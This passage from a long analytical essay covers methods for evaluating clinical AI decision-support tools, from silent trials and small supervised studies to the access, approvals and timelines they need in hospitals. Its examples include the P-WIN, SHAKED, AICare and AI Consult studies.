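Neither critique rests on much data. Sivaraman and colleagues wrote a position paper with no new experiment, and Turchi and colleagues drew their lessons from a small study that had not worked as planned. Counting how often doctors follow advice is also a sensible way to study safety when some of the advice is deliberately wrong. But many of the faults the two papers describe are easy to fix. Researchers can add the patient's age and smoking history to the case, and ask doctors to give a diagnosis in their own words instead of clicking "accept" or "reject".

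Sivaraman and colleagues also recommend showing clinicians a working model early, before the team has decided what the tool is for. When they did this with intensive care clinicians, the AI's treatment recommendations largely did not match what the clinicians expected, and the team moved on to other uses for AI. The team learned this without putting a patient at risk. Better laboratory studies would therefore meet part of the designers' demand, but they cannot show whether a busy doctor would open the tool.

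### Rehearsals and invented patients

A rehearsal comes closer to real working conditions. Staff treat a mannequin or an actor in a real treatment room, with the tool running and colleagues interrupting. The team testing the tool can see whether anyone notices the alert, who reads it out and whether another window covers it. Dutch designers revised ON-TRAC, an aid for resuscitation teams, three times using rehearsals like this.

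Rehearsals suit emergencies, which are short and involve everyone in the room. They would work less well for the kidney tool, which predicts kidney problems up to two days ahead. A rehearsal would have to compress two days into half an hour, and the staff would know that something was about to go wrong. On a real ward, most patients' kidneys are fine, so it is hard for staff to keep paying attention.

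Rehearsals also need patients, usually invented ones. The heart-pump team's invented patients got no response, but invented patients are much more useful for checking software. *Development to implementation to evaluation* (Morrison, Overley and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta built an alert for patients who might have sepsis. An algorithm sorts the patients into four groups by their vital signs. When a doctor orders ordinary salt solution for someone in one of these groups, the alert suggests a different fluid that may lower the risk of death. The team was about to test the alert in a randomised trial, so the alert had to appear only for the right patients.

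The team entered 15 invented patients into the record system and gave them different paths through the hospital. Some stayed in the emergency department, some went to intensive care, and some spent time on a general ward or had been in hospital for more than 30 days. The alert was meant to appear for two of them, and it appeared only for those two. This kind of test needs only the right entries in the record.

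The builders had already replaced an earlier type of alert because it would have appeared whenever saline was in a standard order set, giving doctors many pointless warnings. A team that knows its record system can find such faults before an alert is used in care.

### Simulated hospitals and simulated clinicians

Some teams simulate the hospital on a computer, with a set number of beds, nurses and patients, and watch what happens when they change the alert threshold. Suppose the kidney tool flags 12 patients a day, but the ward's pharmacist only has time to review the drugs of 8. A simulation would show the queue growing, even if all 12 predictions were right. Dorosan, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* that this lets a team compare many arrangements without disrupting care. By April 2024, their search had found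 21 studies that tested decision tools this way, so the method is still uncommon.

These simulations depend on assumptions about what staff do, such as how many alerts they act on. The results may be useful if the assumptions come from records of the same ward, but if they are guesses, the results only show what follows from those guesses.

The problem is most serious when the program replaces the clinician's judgment as well. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) describes a system for studying how psychologists might respond to an AI that rates depression and post-traumatic stress. The system uses data from 276 recorded interviews. A program plays the psychologist, and for each case it accepts the AI's rating, raises it, lowers it or puts off the decision. Cenacchi and colleagues ran 10,000 cases under each of 48 combinations of screen design, time pressure and attitude, for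 a total of 480,000 decisions.

The main result is that asking for confirmation before a simulated psychologist changes the AI's rating increased acceptance by about 23 percentage points. The program's rules largely guarantee this. The program assigns a probability to each possible action and picks one at random. If it picks a change whose probability is below a set level, it replaces the change with an acceptance. The rule can therefore only increase acceptance, and the size of the increase depends on numbers the researchers chose. Real psychologists might behave the same way, or they might find the extra click irritating and stop using the tool.

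Cenacchi and colleagues also report that 95 per cent of decisions took less than about 139 milliseconds, and conclude that the confirmation step hardly slows the work. Nobody could read the screen in that time, so the figure measures the software's speed. Higher acceptance is an improvement only if the AI is usually right in the cases where people would have overruled it.

The system is still useful for checking that the buttons work and that the software records every decision correctly, and it can help researchers choose which designs to test with people. But no psychologist took part in the 480,000 decisions, so those decisions are not evidence of what psychologists would do.

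### Silent trials

A silent trial uses real patients and live data, and lacks only the clinicians' response. At the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *P-WIN deployment*, ran one for 90 days in early 2026. Their model, P-WIN, estimates the risk that a patient in children's intensive care will soon deteriorate badly, for example by having a cardiac arrest or suddenly needing a breathing tube. The trial worked as follows:

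1. Every 30 minutes, software fetched each patient's latest data from the electronic health record and calculated the risk.
2. If the risk passed a threshold that the team had fixed in advance, the software stored an alert where clinicians could not see it. It then stored no more alerts for that patient for 12 hours.
3. The team later checked which patients had deteriorated. It counted an event as detected if an alert had come between one and 24 hours beforehand.
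4. It compared the results with those of an older warning tool, and with the patients whom staff had named as high-risk at their twice-daily meetings.

The 1,005 patients had 99 events that the team could use. P-WIN detected 73 per cent of them, the older tool 39 per cent and the staff meetings 23 per cent. The figure for the meetings is only roughly comparable, because staff were looking 12 hours ahead and also named patients for other reasons, such as a risky breathing tube removal.

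The team had earlier tested P-WIN on the same hospital's past records, so it could check whether the model did worse on live data:

| | Past records, 2021–2022 | Silent trial, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Events detected | 80% | 73% |
| Alerts per patient per day | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Admissions with an alert in which P-WIN detected the first event | 11% | 12% |

The drop from 80 to 73 per cent could be due to chance. In this hospital, past records predicted the model's performance fairly accurately. They may do so less accurately in hospitals where the model's makers have never worked.

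The alert count is one of the most practical results of a silent trial. The average was 0.21 alerts per patient per day, which suggests about 20 alerts a day in a unit that usually held about 96 patients. About 4 in 100 alerts came before an event, so staff would have had to respond to about 25 alerts for each useful one. Tweedy and colleagues accept that this may be too many for alerts that interrupt people. They suggest displaying moderate risks quietly and interrupting staff only for the highest.

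The trial also exposed technical problems. Fetching the data and calculating the risks for the whole unit took about eight minutes, which is acceptable when the warning comes hours ahead. But 18 rounds took more than half an hour, by which time the next round was already due. Requests to the record system sometimes failed, and the software then used older data. Tweedy and colleagues want to fix this before any clinician relies on the tool.

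The team also learned that it might not need such a complicated model. P-WIN uses 550 pieces of information about each patient, but a version that used only 12 detected 69 per cent of events, which was not clearly worse than the full model. A hospital with fewer technical staff might prefer the smaller version. The team could compare the two versions on the same patients without asking anyone to use either, so ward staff would not notice this kind of formative evaluation.

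### Faults in the data

Missing data can do more damage than delayed data. Before starting its fluid trial, the Emory team ran the algorithm silently and checked 25 patients by hand. Four were missing a vital sign. The record system had entered a zero instead, and the algorithm had still assigned these patients to groups. The alert was meant for a group with low blood pressure, so a missing reading might have made a healthy patient look like a candidate for it. The team changed the rules to exclude patients with missing readings, checked another 25 and found no errors.

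This fault was in the connection between the algorithm and the record system, so a test on a clean set of past records would probably have missed it. Careful preparation does not always prevent such problems. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* describes a team that matched each item in its past data to its counterpart in the live record, but the live data still differed from the past data once the model was running.

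How long a team must wait for results depends on what the model predicts. According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, a silent trial must last longer when the outcome is rare or when the model predicts further ahead. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that a model predicting how long heart patients will stay at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran silently for six months and 1,052 admissions. The Emory team needed only 50 patients to find and fix its zeros, because it was checking arithmetic and did not have to wait for patients' outcomes.

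Researchers can learn much less from some silent trials than from these. Lana Tikhomirov, who worked on the review of silent trials that Adelaide University announced in February 2026, said that some used measures with no clinical value. She said others did the bare minimum and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Melissa McCradden, another reviewer, leads CANAIRI, a project that is writing guidance for such trials. Until hospitals adopt a common standard, they can learn little from a company's claim that it tested its tool silently.

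### What a silent trial cannot show

Clinicians do not see the alerts in a silent trial, so the trial cannot show how they would respond. For some patients in Philadelphia, P-WIN stored an alert every 12 hours for three days before the first event. Staff might have watched these children more closely, or they might have stopped reading the alerts by the fourth.

Silent testing also makes it hard to tell which alerts are false alarms. Suppose the kidney tool flags a patient, and a nurse who hasn't seen the alert notices that he is passing little urine and calls a doctor. The doctor stops a drug, and the patient's kidneys recover. The team will count the alert as wrong, although the patient was in danger. It can find some, but not all, of these cases by reading the notes.

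Teams can partly allow for clinicians' behaviour by making assumptions about it. Many hospitals let staff mute a sepsis alert for a while, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* estimates how muting affects the second version of Epic's model. With muting included, discrimination fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance. A hospital that measured only the model's raw scores would have missed this problem. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early on, and a nurse who mutes the alert then will not see a later, correct warning. The estimate comes from one health system and from a version of the model not adjusted to that system's patients.

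A more accurate or earlier prediction can even be less useful. *Tempo* (2025) describes two sepsis alerts that one team built in succession. The first detected patients who already showed signs of severe sepsis, and clinicians found it redundant because they were usually treating these patients by then. The second predicted sepsis before it was obvious, but clinicians liked it less, and it led to fewer changes in care. Many of the patients seemed stable when the alert arrived, and nobody had agreed on what staff should do about a patient who might become ill later.

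In a silent trial, the new alert would probably have looked like an improvement because it gave earlier warning. Staff had no plan for stable patients, which interviews might have revealed if someone had thought to ask, and which a short period of live use was bound to reveal.

### Google's eye scanner in Thailand

The best-known example of a tool doing worse in live use than in the laboratory is Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, which failed in Thai clinics. In a 2020 study, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google examined its use in the clinics, where nurses take the photographs. The system rejected 21 per cent of the images as too poor to assess.

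Many clinics had no room that nurses could darken properly, so the photographs came out dim or blurred, and nurses with a long queue had little time to retake them. Google had built the system to reject doubtful images to avoid mistakes. This was a reasonable precaution in a laboratory, but in the clinics it meant sending patients to a specialist elsewhere, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong in the picture.

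Sivaraman and colleagues cite this study as an example of how AI tools fall short outside the laboratory, but live use may not have been the only way to expose the problem. Thai nurses were already photographing retinas and sending the pictures to specialists. If Google had run its system silently on those pictures for a month, it would probably have found that the system rejected far too many. Observing a few clinics would have revealed the bright rooms. Live use was more important for learning what followed a rejection, such as how nurses explained it and whether patients were willing to travel.

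The Philadelphia results also suggest that when a team tests a model on the kind of data it will receive in live use, its accuracy there can be close to what the team expected. The larger surprises come from how people act on the model's output, which the team can observe only by letting clinicians use the tool.

### Small supervised studies

Vasey and colleagues wrote the 2022 DECIDE-AI guideline for this stage. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 that apply to almost any medical study. Researchers following it should describe, among other things, who used the tool and how they were trained, how the tool fitted into the work, what errors occurred, how often clinicians agreed with the tool and whether anyone changed it during the study.

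DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline. It is useful because it leads researchers to report things they might otherwise leave out, such as how many clinicians stopped using the tool. It does not specify how many patients to include or how good the results must be to justify a large trial.

That was the main result for SHAKED, a system built on several language models at Rambam Health Care Campus, a hospital in Haifa, Israel. It reads emergency patients' data and suggests diagnoses and treatments. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week study that followed the DECIDE-AI approach and appeared in *Nature Medicine*. The study covered 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, one using SHAKED and the other working as usual.

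Experts reviewed 100 of SHAKED's outputs and judged 99 appropriate. The researchers found no harm to patients. But use of the system fell from 68 per cent to 30 per cent over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28 per cent with each hour of a shift. For example, if a doctor had a 60 per cent chance of opening SHAKED for a patient at the start of a shift, the chance would be about 29 per cent after four hours and 10 per cent after eight.

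Yesil blames tired doctors for the overall decline. Fatigue could explain why use fell within a shift, but not why it fell from one week to the next, since doctors presumably worked similar shifts throughout. The weekly decline may have occurred because the novelty wore off or because doctors learned which patients they could manage without help. Even within a shift, use may have fallen because the later hours were busier. A team would need to know the cause before changing the design, because a faster screen would help a hurried doctor but not one who had concluded that the advice was seldom needed.

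None of the earlier tests could have measured this decline. Doctors in a vignette study have agreed to use the tool for an hour, and doctors in a silent trial don't use it at all. A rehearsal could imitate a crowded department, but no hospital would run one for four weeks.

The study was too small to show whether SHAKED is safe. One output in 100 was poor, but the true rate could still be about 5 in 100. Even if all 1,138 patients had been in the unit with SHAKED and none had been harmed, the true rate of harm could still be about 1 in 380. The two units may also have differed in ways unrelated to the software.

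The study did provide a check on more enthusiastic accounts. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reported in July that SHAKED's developers said it had shortened the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. In the four-week study, patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. Consultations were about nine minutes quicker with SHAKED, a difference that could be due to chance. The two accounts measure slightly different things over different periods, but the study deserves more weight because it had a comparison group.

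The study also found that the odds of doctors using SHAKED were about three times as high when they were consulting radiology, so they evidently thought it worth opening for some decisions. If the developers were free to revise the design, they could make the advice appear automatically for those decisions only, then test the tool for another four weeks. Freezing the design would mean starting a large trial with a tool whose use had already fallen to 30 per cent.

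## Getting access to clinicians, patients and records

A small supervised study like the SHAKED study needs doctors who will use the tool, a department where they can use it, patients, and a live connection to the patients' records. An outside team has to request each of these, usually from a different person, and may get some without the others.

### Four kinds of access

Clinicians control their own time, within the limits their managers set, and they guard it because working with researchers takes them away from patients. The German experts Giebel and colleagues interviewed said doctors who help develop a tool usually do so as a sideline. Nurses and other carers had sometimes been too busy to enter the data developers needed.

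Hospital managers control access to wards, clinics and meetings. University Hospitals Sussex's *What is a Letter of Access or Research Passport?* explains that hosting visiting researchers raises questions of responsibility, accountability, patient safety and duty of care. If a visitor upsets a patient or repeats something overheard, the hospital may be held responsible.

Access to patients depends on an ethics committee, the clinicians treating them and the patients themselves. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report the Kenyan trial of AI Consult in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Of 10,913 eligible patients, 322 declined to take part. The researchers had to exclude a larger group, another 570 patients, because the clinical officer who saw them had not consented to the trial.

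Hospitals are responsible for keeping records confidential, and their IT staff control the software, often together with the company that supplies it. Permission to enter a ward does not include permission to read the records there. In Britain, a visiting researcher may need an honorary research contract, under which she is answerable to the hospital but not employed by it. *Research in the NHS*, a guide from NIHR, the country's main public funder of health research, notes that this contract gives no access to confidential patient information without consent. A researcher who has patients' consent to see their information does not need the contract.

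A vignette study needs only clinicians' time, while a silent trial needs records but hardly any of the ward staff's time. A live evaluation needs all four kinds of access, and a team can easily fall short on one. Hospital B, for example, gave the heart-pump designers interviews but did not let them attend its meeting.

### What an outside team needs

Designers at an English university who wanted to watch doctors review patients' drugs on a ward, before designing the display for the kidney tool, would first need a clinician to sponsor them. Lu, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Deploying clinical machine learning?*, interviewed seven people in Boston with experience of building such tools for hospitals. They recommend finding a "clinical champion", a practising specialist who can promote the project within hierarchies that are "impenetrable to outsiders" and find colleagues to try prototypes.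 Some hospitals formally require a sponsor. Queen Mary University of London's *Research Passport Guidance for Research Management Governance Officers* (2025) tells staff to get an email from someone with clinical responsibilities at Barts Health, a group of London hospitals, before they let a researcher in.

The designers also need approval from the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England. The kidney team will probably need approval from an NHS ethics committee too, because patients will be present on the ward round. They would not need the committee's approval if they only wanted to interview staff, though this rule used to be stricter. Bournemouth University's *HRA respond to paper outlining concerns over study set up delays* (2019) describes a study of health care staff, submitted in 2013, whose approvals involved about 89 people.

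Meanwhile, the hospital checks whether it has the staff and facilities to host the study, and whether the study fits the way it treats patients. According to Lancaster University's *NHS Site Set Up, Research Passports and Modifications to Approved Studies*, the team can send the hospital its documents once the Health Research Authority has made an initial assessment, so the two reviews can overlap.

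Each researcher then needs personal permission to be on site. University staff usually apply with a research passport, a form on which their employer records its checks on them. The Health Research Authority's *What is a research passport and who needs one?* exempts people whom the NHS already employs and students on health care placements. As University of Bristol's *Research Passports* points out, the passport is about the researcher and not the project, so other hospitals should generally accept it. The checks depend on what the researcher will do. RDaSH's *Research passport honorary collaboration contract honorary research contract letter of access procedure*, from an NHS trust in northern England, sets them out in detail. These are some of the main cases for research with adults:

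| What the researcher will do | Criminal record check | Document needed |
|---|---|---|
| Interview staff on NHS premises | None | Letter of access |
| Observe or interview patients in person | Standard | Letter of access |
| Treat patients | Enhanced | Honorary research contract |
| Read identifiable records on NHS premises, with no effect on care | None | Letter of access |
| Analyse anonymised data | None | None |

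Researchers who meet patients also need clearance from an occupational health service. A research passport lasts at most three years. Nobody may start until the trust has confirmed that it can host the study.

With these permissions, the designers can watch the ward round. They need three more before they can run the kidney tool silently on current patients:

1. A data agreement states which records the team will receive, what it may do with them and how long it may keep them. If the team wants confidential records without asking each patient, it must also apply to a national advisory group.
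2. In a security review, hospital staff check where the data will go, who can log in and what would happen if someone attacked the system.
3. The hospital's IT staff connect the tool to the electronic health record. Lu and colleagues note that many hospital systems do not support shared technical standards, which makes the work more expensive. Giebel and colleagues' experts added that German hospitals have too few IT specialists and pay them too little.

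The NHS R&D Forum's *NIHR update on 150-day set-up* (2026) reports that British hospitals commonly repeated a review of data handling that the Health Research Authority had already done. One trust stopped routinely repeating the review for studies it did not sponsor, and complex commercial studies there now start sooner.

### How long permission takes

The Health Research Authority's *Research applications in the UK reviewed faster than ever in 2025* gives a median approval time of 70 days for studies without a commercial sponsor. Applications to use confidential records without consent took less than 30 days if they resembled earlier ones, and less than 60 days if they needed a full review.

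An approved study can still take months to open to participants. The October 2025 figures in the UK government's *UK Clinical Research Delivery key performance indicators* show that only 49 per cent of studies opened within 60 days of their approval letter, against a target of 90 per cent. A team that waits 70 days for approval and another 60 to open has waited more than four months, not counting the time it took to find a sponsor. These figures cover all kinds of health research, so a study of a decision tool could be quicker or slower.

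Hospitals and regulators can speed up the set-up process. The UK government's *Government drives forward its 150 day clinical trial target* (2026) reports that the average set-up time for commercial trials fell from 169 days to 122 in a year, after ministers made faster set-up a priority. But a university team with an unfinished prototype may not benefit as much as a drug company.

A study that spans two countries can need approval from a second committee. Before the study in which Nigerian health workers wrote care plans with and without a language model, the team needed approval in Nigeria and at Yale University. AEA RCT Registry's *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* dates the Nigerian approval to 17 October 2024 and Yale's, which appears to have been for a change to the study, to 23 January 2025. Work in the clinics began on 30 January, according to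 a later registry entry, 15 weeks after the Nigerian approval and one week after Yale's. The team may have been waiting for Yale, though it could also have been busy with other preparations.

### Barriers to testing and barriers to use

Most research on why hospitals don't use more AI is about barriers to adoption, which keep clinicians from using a tool in their daily work even if it has done well in tests. The designers' complaints are about barriers to evaluation, such as a hospital's refusal to connect an untested tool, which keeps anyone from finding out whether the tool works. The research therefore supports these complaints less than it may appear to.

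Giebel and colleagues collected 309 statements about problems in their 15 interviews in the summer of 2023. A third (102) concerned users, for instance that a tool would create extra work or that staff would trust it too readily. Only 17 (5.5 per cent) concerned studies. Experts said that ethics approval could be slow or refused, that studies had too little funding, and that few had followed patients forward in time. The interviewers asked about problems in development and clinical use, not specifically about evaluation, so the small number of statements about studies is not evidence that testing is easy.

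The evidence on ethics committees is thin. One researcher said that approval to use patients' data took a very long time, and had heard from colleagues that committees refused it because the project was a technical AI study. The account of refusals is second-hand, and both complaints concern data, not live tests of unfinished designs. Such refusals would still be a serious obstacle, since a team without data cannot run even the safest tests. Some of the experts considered data protection a real obstacle, while others thought people used it as an excuse to avoid AI.

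*Real-World Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Bogner, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed only tools that hospitals and clinics had put into use. The review screened 10,875 records and found 13 suitable studies, nine of which reported something that had helped or hindered the tool. From these it identified 16 barriers and 12 facilitators. The common barriers were algorithms that clinicians could not interpret, poor data, a bad fit with the work, and users who lacked the skills or motivation. The facilitators included asking clinicians early what they needed, winning the support of respected colleagues, and having solid evidence.

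None of the 16 barriers concerned law or cost. Bogner and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have settled cost before they installed anything. Access is probably missing for a similar reason. If a hospital's IT department never approved a tool, the tool was never in use, so the review could not include it. The review also rests on only 26 quoted passages, and its search ended in May 2022, before hospitals began using today's language models. It is better read as a list of possible problems than as a ranking.

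A team that cannot get the access to clinicians, patients and records it needs for a proper test will later find it harder to persuade anyone to use its tool.

### What 16 clinicians can show

Limited access leads to small studies. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare, which charts how a patient's risk has changed from visit to visit. It estimates the risk of dying within a year for people on dialysis and the risk of a premature birth for women expecting twins or more. The 16 participants were 11 doctors, two nurses, two medical students and an intern, from three departments in two Chinese hospitals. The team recruited them through professional contacts, paid them and obtained ethics approval at each hospital.

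Zhu and colleagues tested AICare on past records, without needing access to a ward or to current patients. They call the study "real-world", and the hospitals do have AICare installed, but the participants sat in a quiet office and assessed ten past patients, five with AICare and five without. Each session lasted at most 75 minutes, so the whole experiment took no more than 20 hours of clinicians' time.

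Missing data shrank the sample further. The team could time only 12 participants, three of them junior, and compared accuracy for only the eight from one department. Those eight got 29 of 40 assessments right with AICare and 25 of 40 without it. The three juniors among them got 9 of 15 right with the tool and 11 of 15 without it. Either difference could easily be due to chance.

The results were clearer for the 16 clinicians as a group. They found the work less demanding with AICare and rated their confidence at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 3.3 without it. A tool that makes clinicians more confident but not more accurate could be dangerous, and this study was too small to show whether AICare has this effect.

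A study of this size is much better at finding faults. One chief physician noticed that the written summary mentioned a digestive disease when the patient's record showed none. Several participants found the main chart messy when it displayed many measurements at once. One person is enough to reveal a fault of this kind. A problem that would trouble a quarter of all clinicians has a 99 per cent chance of troubling at least one of 16 chosen at random, but the chance falls to 56 per cent for a problem that would trouble one in 20. The team's professional contacts were not a random sample, and they may have been more patient with the software than strangers would be.

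### Ten complete diaries

*DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that needed even less access. DR. INFO is a language-model assistant that answers doctors' questions and cites its sources. In October 2025, 25 doctors and four medical students in Portugal used it for five working days on their own phones and computers. The study collected no patient data and did not connect to any records, so Portuguese law did not require ethics committee approval. But nobody checked whether the answers were correct, and everyone who wrote the study had ties to the company that makes DR. INFO.

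Participants were supposed to fill in a short diary each day. Twenty-seven did so on the first day and 12 on the fifth, and only ten completed all five days. Ratings stayed high throughout, but people who dislike a tool are more likely to stop filling in forms about it. Readers also can't tell whether those who stopped had quit using DR. INFO or had only quit the diary. The SHAKED study could report falling use because it measured how often doctors opened the tool, which a developer can record without asking anyone.

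Sixteen participants answered the final question, which asked how likely they were to recommend DR. INFO to a colleague, and 13 did not. The company's score is the percentage who answered 9 or 10 out of 10 minus the percentage who answered 6 or less. Thirteen people gave a 9 or 10 and nobody gave 6 or less, so the score was 81. Corga da Silva and colleagues calculated that it would have been 45 if everyone who skipped the question had given a 7 or 8, and zero if they had all given 6 or less.

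The pilot therefore cannot show that doctors in general like DR. INFO, let alone that it improves their decisions. It did identify problems for the developers to work on, which is a reasonable result for such an inexpensive formative study. Eight of the 16 participants complained that the tool was slow, and six that its answers were too general.

### Many patients, few clinicians

A trial can have thousands of patients and still have too few clinicians. In the Kenyan trial, 103 clinical officers saw the 9,691 enrolled patients, about 94 each. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, partly because a careful officer is careful with all of them, so adding another of that officer's patients provides less information than adding a patient of a new officer.

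Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of patients per clinician. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if one clinician's patients have outcomes no more alike than those of different clinicians' patients, and 1 if all of a clinician's patients have the same outcome. Dividing the total number of patients by the design effect gives the number of unrelated patients who would provide as much information.

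| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Patients' worth of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9,691 |
| 0.0056 | 1.52 | About 6,400 |
| 0.01 | 1.93 | About 5,000 |
| 0.05 | 5.65 | About 1,700 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial assuming a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer, which implies a correlation of about 0.0056. If the true correlation was 0.05, the trial had only about a quarter of the information they expected. It had even less if some officers saw many more patients than others.

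Adding more patients per officer would not solve the problem. With a correlation of 0.05, doubling the number of patients per officer raises the total from about 1,700 patients' worth of information to only 1,900, while doubling the number of officers raises it to 3,400. The 103 officers could never supply more than about 2,060 patients' worth, however many patients they saw.

Hospital trials usually have fewer clinicians than this. If a trial had 16, as in the AICare experiment, and each treated 94 patients, it would include 1,504 patients but provide only about as much information as 270 independent patients. A hospital can easily add patients by running the trial longer. To add clinicians, researchers must persuade and train more people, and often start again at another hospital.

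### What has widened access

Researchers in the Kenyan study had good access because the clinics were partners in the work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* has 18 authors, of whom ten worked for Penda Health, seven for OpenAI, which makes the underlying language model, and one for Nairobi County. Penda could provide the clinics, clinicians, patients and record system, so OpenAI did not have to negotiate with a different organisation for each.

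Such a partnership makes an evaluation less independent, since people who built a tool or run the clinics would like it to succeed. The later trial reduced this problem by bringing in outside researchers and six independent family doctors, who judged patients' outcomes without knowing which group each patient was in. Two of the trial's authors declared that they held stock options in Penda. Even with the partnership, the trial still needed approval from an ethics committee, two county governments and a national science commission. Its results come from a single private network of city clinics that already audited its clinicians' work, so they may not apply to a public hospital.

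Close relationships also take time to build. Zhu and colleagues developed AICare with senior kidney doctors and obstetricians over six years, twice the length of an ordinary research grant.

Paying clinicians is quicker. Giebel and colleagues offered €120 for an interview, so 100 interviews would have cost €12,000 at most. The experts asked for the money in only four of the 15 interviews, which suggests that most of those who agreed had other reasons for taking part. Four more people the team contacted never replied, and it is unclear whether a larger payment would have persuaded them. For research on a ward, the harder problem is covering the clinician's work while she is away, and money helps with that only if the hospital can find a replacement.

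Building a tool into the record system also saves clinicians' time. Officers using AI Consult do not have to open another program or enter anything twice. The researchers could also switch the tool on or off for each officer's login, which made the trial easier to randomise. The language model cost about four US cents per patient. However, this integration depends on the company that supplies the record system and on correct settings. During the trial, a mistake in the settings gave some officers in the comparison group access to AI Consult, which affected 45 visits.

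Outside researchers may also depend on the organisations that own the software. Penda and its supplier will set up a test copy of the whole system for other researchers if Penda and the supplier approve a one-page proposal. They charge $700 for setup and up to $500 a month to run it, so the first year can cost up to $6,700. A team can use the copy to examine how the tool works, but it would still have to find its own clinicians and patients.

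## Why evaluations take months or years

Through their partnership with Penda Health, the researchers who tested AI Consult in Kenya had nearly everything an outside team has to ask for. Even so, the result was published 14 months after the first patient took part, and patients were involved for only a little over three of those months.

An evaluation involves getting approval, signing contracts, installing the tool, training staff, enrolling patients, following them up, analysing the results and publishing them. Some of the time this takes is unavoidable. For example, a study that measures how patients are doing after 90 days has to follow each patient for 90 days. But much of the time is spent waiting for people to review forms or hold meetings.

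### The timetable of the Kenyan trial

Penda's preparations took about as long as everything that followed:

| Part | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Using, checking and rebuilding the first version | February 2024 to January 2025 | About 11 months |
| Giving the second version to half the clinicians | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 11 weeks |
| Enrolling patients in the randomised trial | 22 April to 16 July 2025 | 12 weeks |
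| Following up the last patients | To 30 July 2025 | 2 weeks |
| Analysis and writing | To 16 December 2025 | 20 weeks |
| Review by the journal | To 2 June 2026 | 24 weeks |
| Preparing the accepted paper for publication | To 26 June 2026 | 3 weeks |

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* describes the preparations. Penda's quality team read 100 randomly chosen cases in which clinicians had used the first version of the tool, and found no unsafe advice. While building the second version, the team tried having the tool check the notes only when a patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, so the team moved the checks earlier.

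In late January 2025, Penda gave the second version of the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and kept revising it for a month. Staff watched clinicians at every clinic and found that the tool slowed down when many people used it at once, which earlier tests had not revealed. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Penda also found that clinicians were leaving the most serious warnings unresolved almost as often as colleagues who couldn't see them, so it coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers.

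It was worth delaying the randomised trial beyond January, because Penda would otherwise have tested a slow tool that clinicians mostly ignored.

The trial began only four days after the earlier study ended. The ethics committee's reference number for the trial dates from 2025, so the review probably took less than four months. Kenya's medical device regulator decided the tool was outside its remit, so the team didn't have to submit another application.

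Because the trial started so soon, half of Penda's clinicians had only just finished 11 weeks of using the tool, and they seemed to have learned from it. The share of their visits in which the first check produced a serious warning fell from 45 to 35 per cent. If some of them then joined the trial's comparison group, they brought what they had learned with them, which would make the tool look less useful than it was.

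After the last patient's follow-up, people still had to do much of the remaining work. Two family doctors independently judged each reported treatment failure, and the panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and 1,000 serious warnings. Hiring more reviewers can speed this up. Peer review can catch mistakes, but the journal's 24 weeks are harder to justify as a delay to patient care. Penda and OpenAI released their earlier study online in July 2025, about three months after its last visit, without waiting for a journal.

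### England's chest-imaging programme

The Kenyan timetable doesn't list contracts or installation separately because Penda had already dealt with both. A programme in England shows how long these steps can take. In 2023, NHS England gave 12 regional networks £21 million for AI tools that help staff read chest X-rays and CT scans. The networks cover 66 trusts, the NHS organisations that run hospitals. Many of the tools move suspicious scans to the front of the queue, but a person still makes every decision.

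*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) compared the plan with what happened in ten of the networks, three of which were studied closely.

| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Signing contracts | By November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks |
| First use in patient care | December 2023 | May 2024 at the earliest sites; between July 2024 and January 2025 in the three networks |
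| Trusts using the tools | 66 | 24 in November 2024; 43 in June 2025 |

The delays had many causes. Each network received between four and nine bids, some with so much technical paperwork that panel members struggled to compare them. Companies that lost asked for explanations, and some brought legal challenges. The networks had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts, so some trusts did their own contracting, which added several weeks.

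Installation was often just as repetitive. Trusts used different imaging software, so suppliers often had to connect the same tool again at each one. Many trusts would not accept safety and data-protection documents on another trust's form, and some of the committees that approved the documents seldom met. Staff who were already busy had to do all this work over a winter.

The tasks were necessary, since a hospital should check where its patients' scans are going and what happens if the software fails, but most of the waiting was avoidable. At one trust, approval came sooner because the safety officer went through the hazards in an extended project meeting. One network avoided repeating the work because it had already given its trusts the same imaging software. Dedicated project managers also helped, but some trusts gave the job to clinicians or IT staff on top of their normal duties.

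The trusts were buying these finished, nationally funded products rather than studying them, so research ethics rules did not cause the delays. This supports the view that hospitals cause much of the delay themselves. A research team trying a prototype on one ward could skip the competition between suppliers, but it would still have to connect the tool to hospital software and go through local safety checks.

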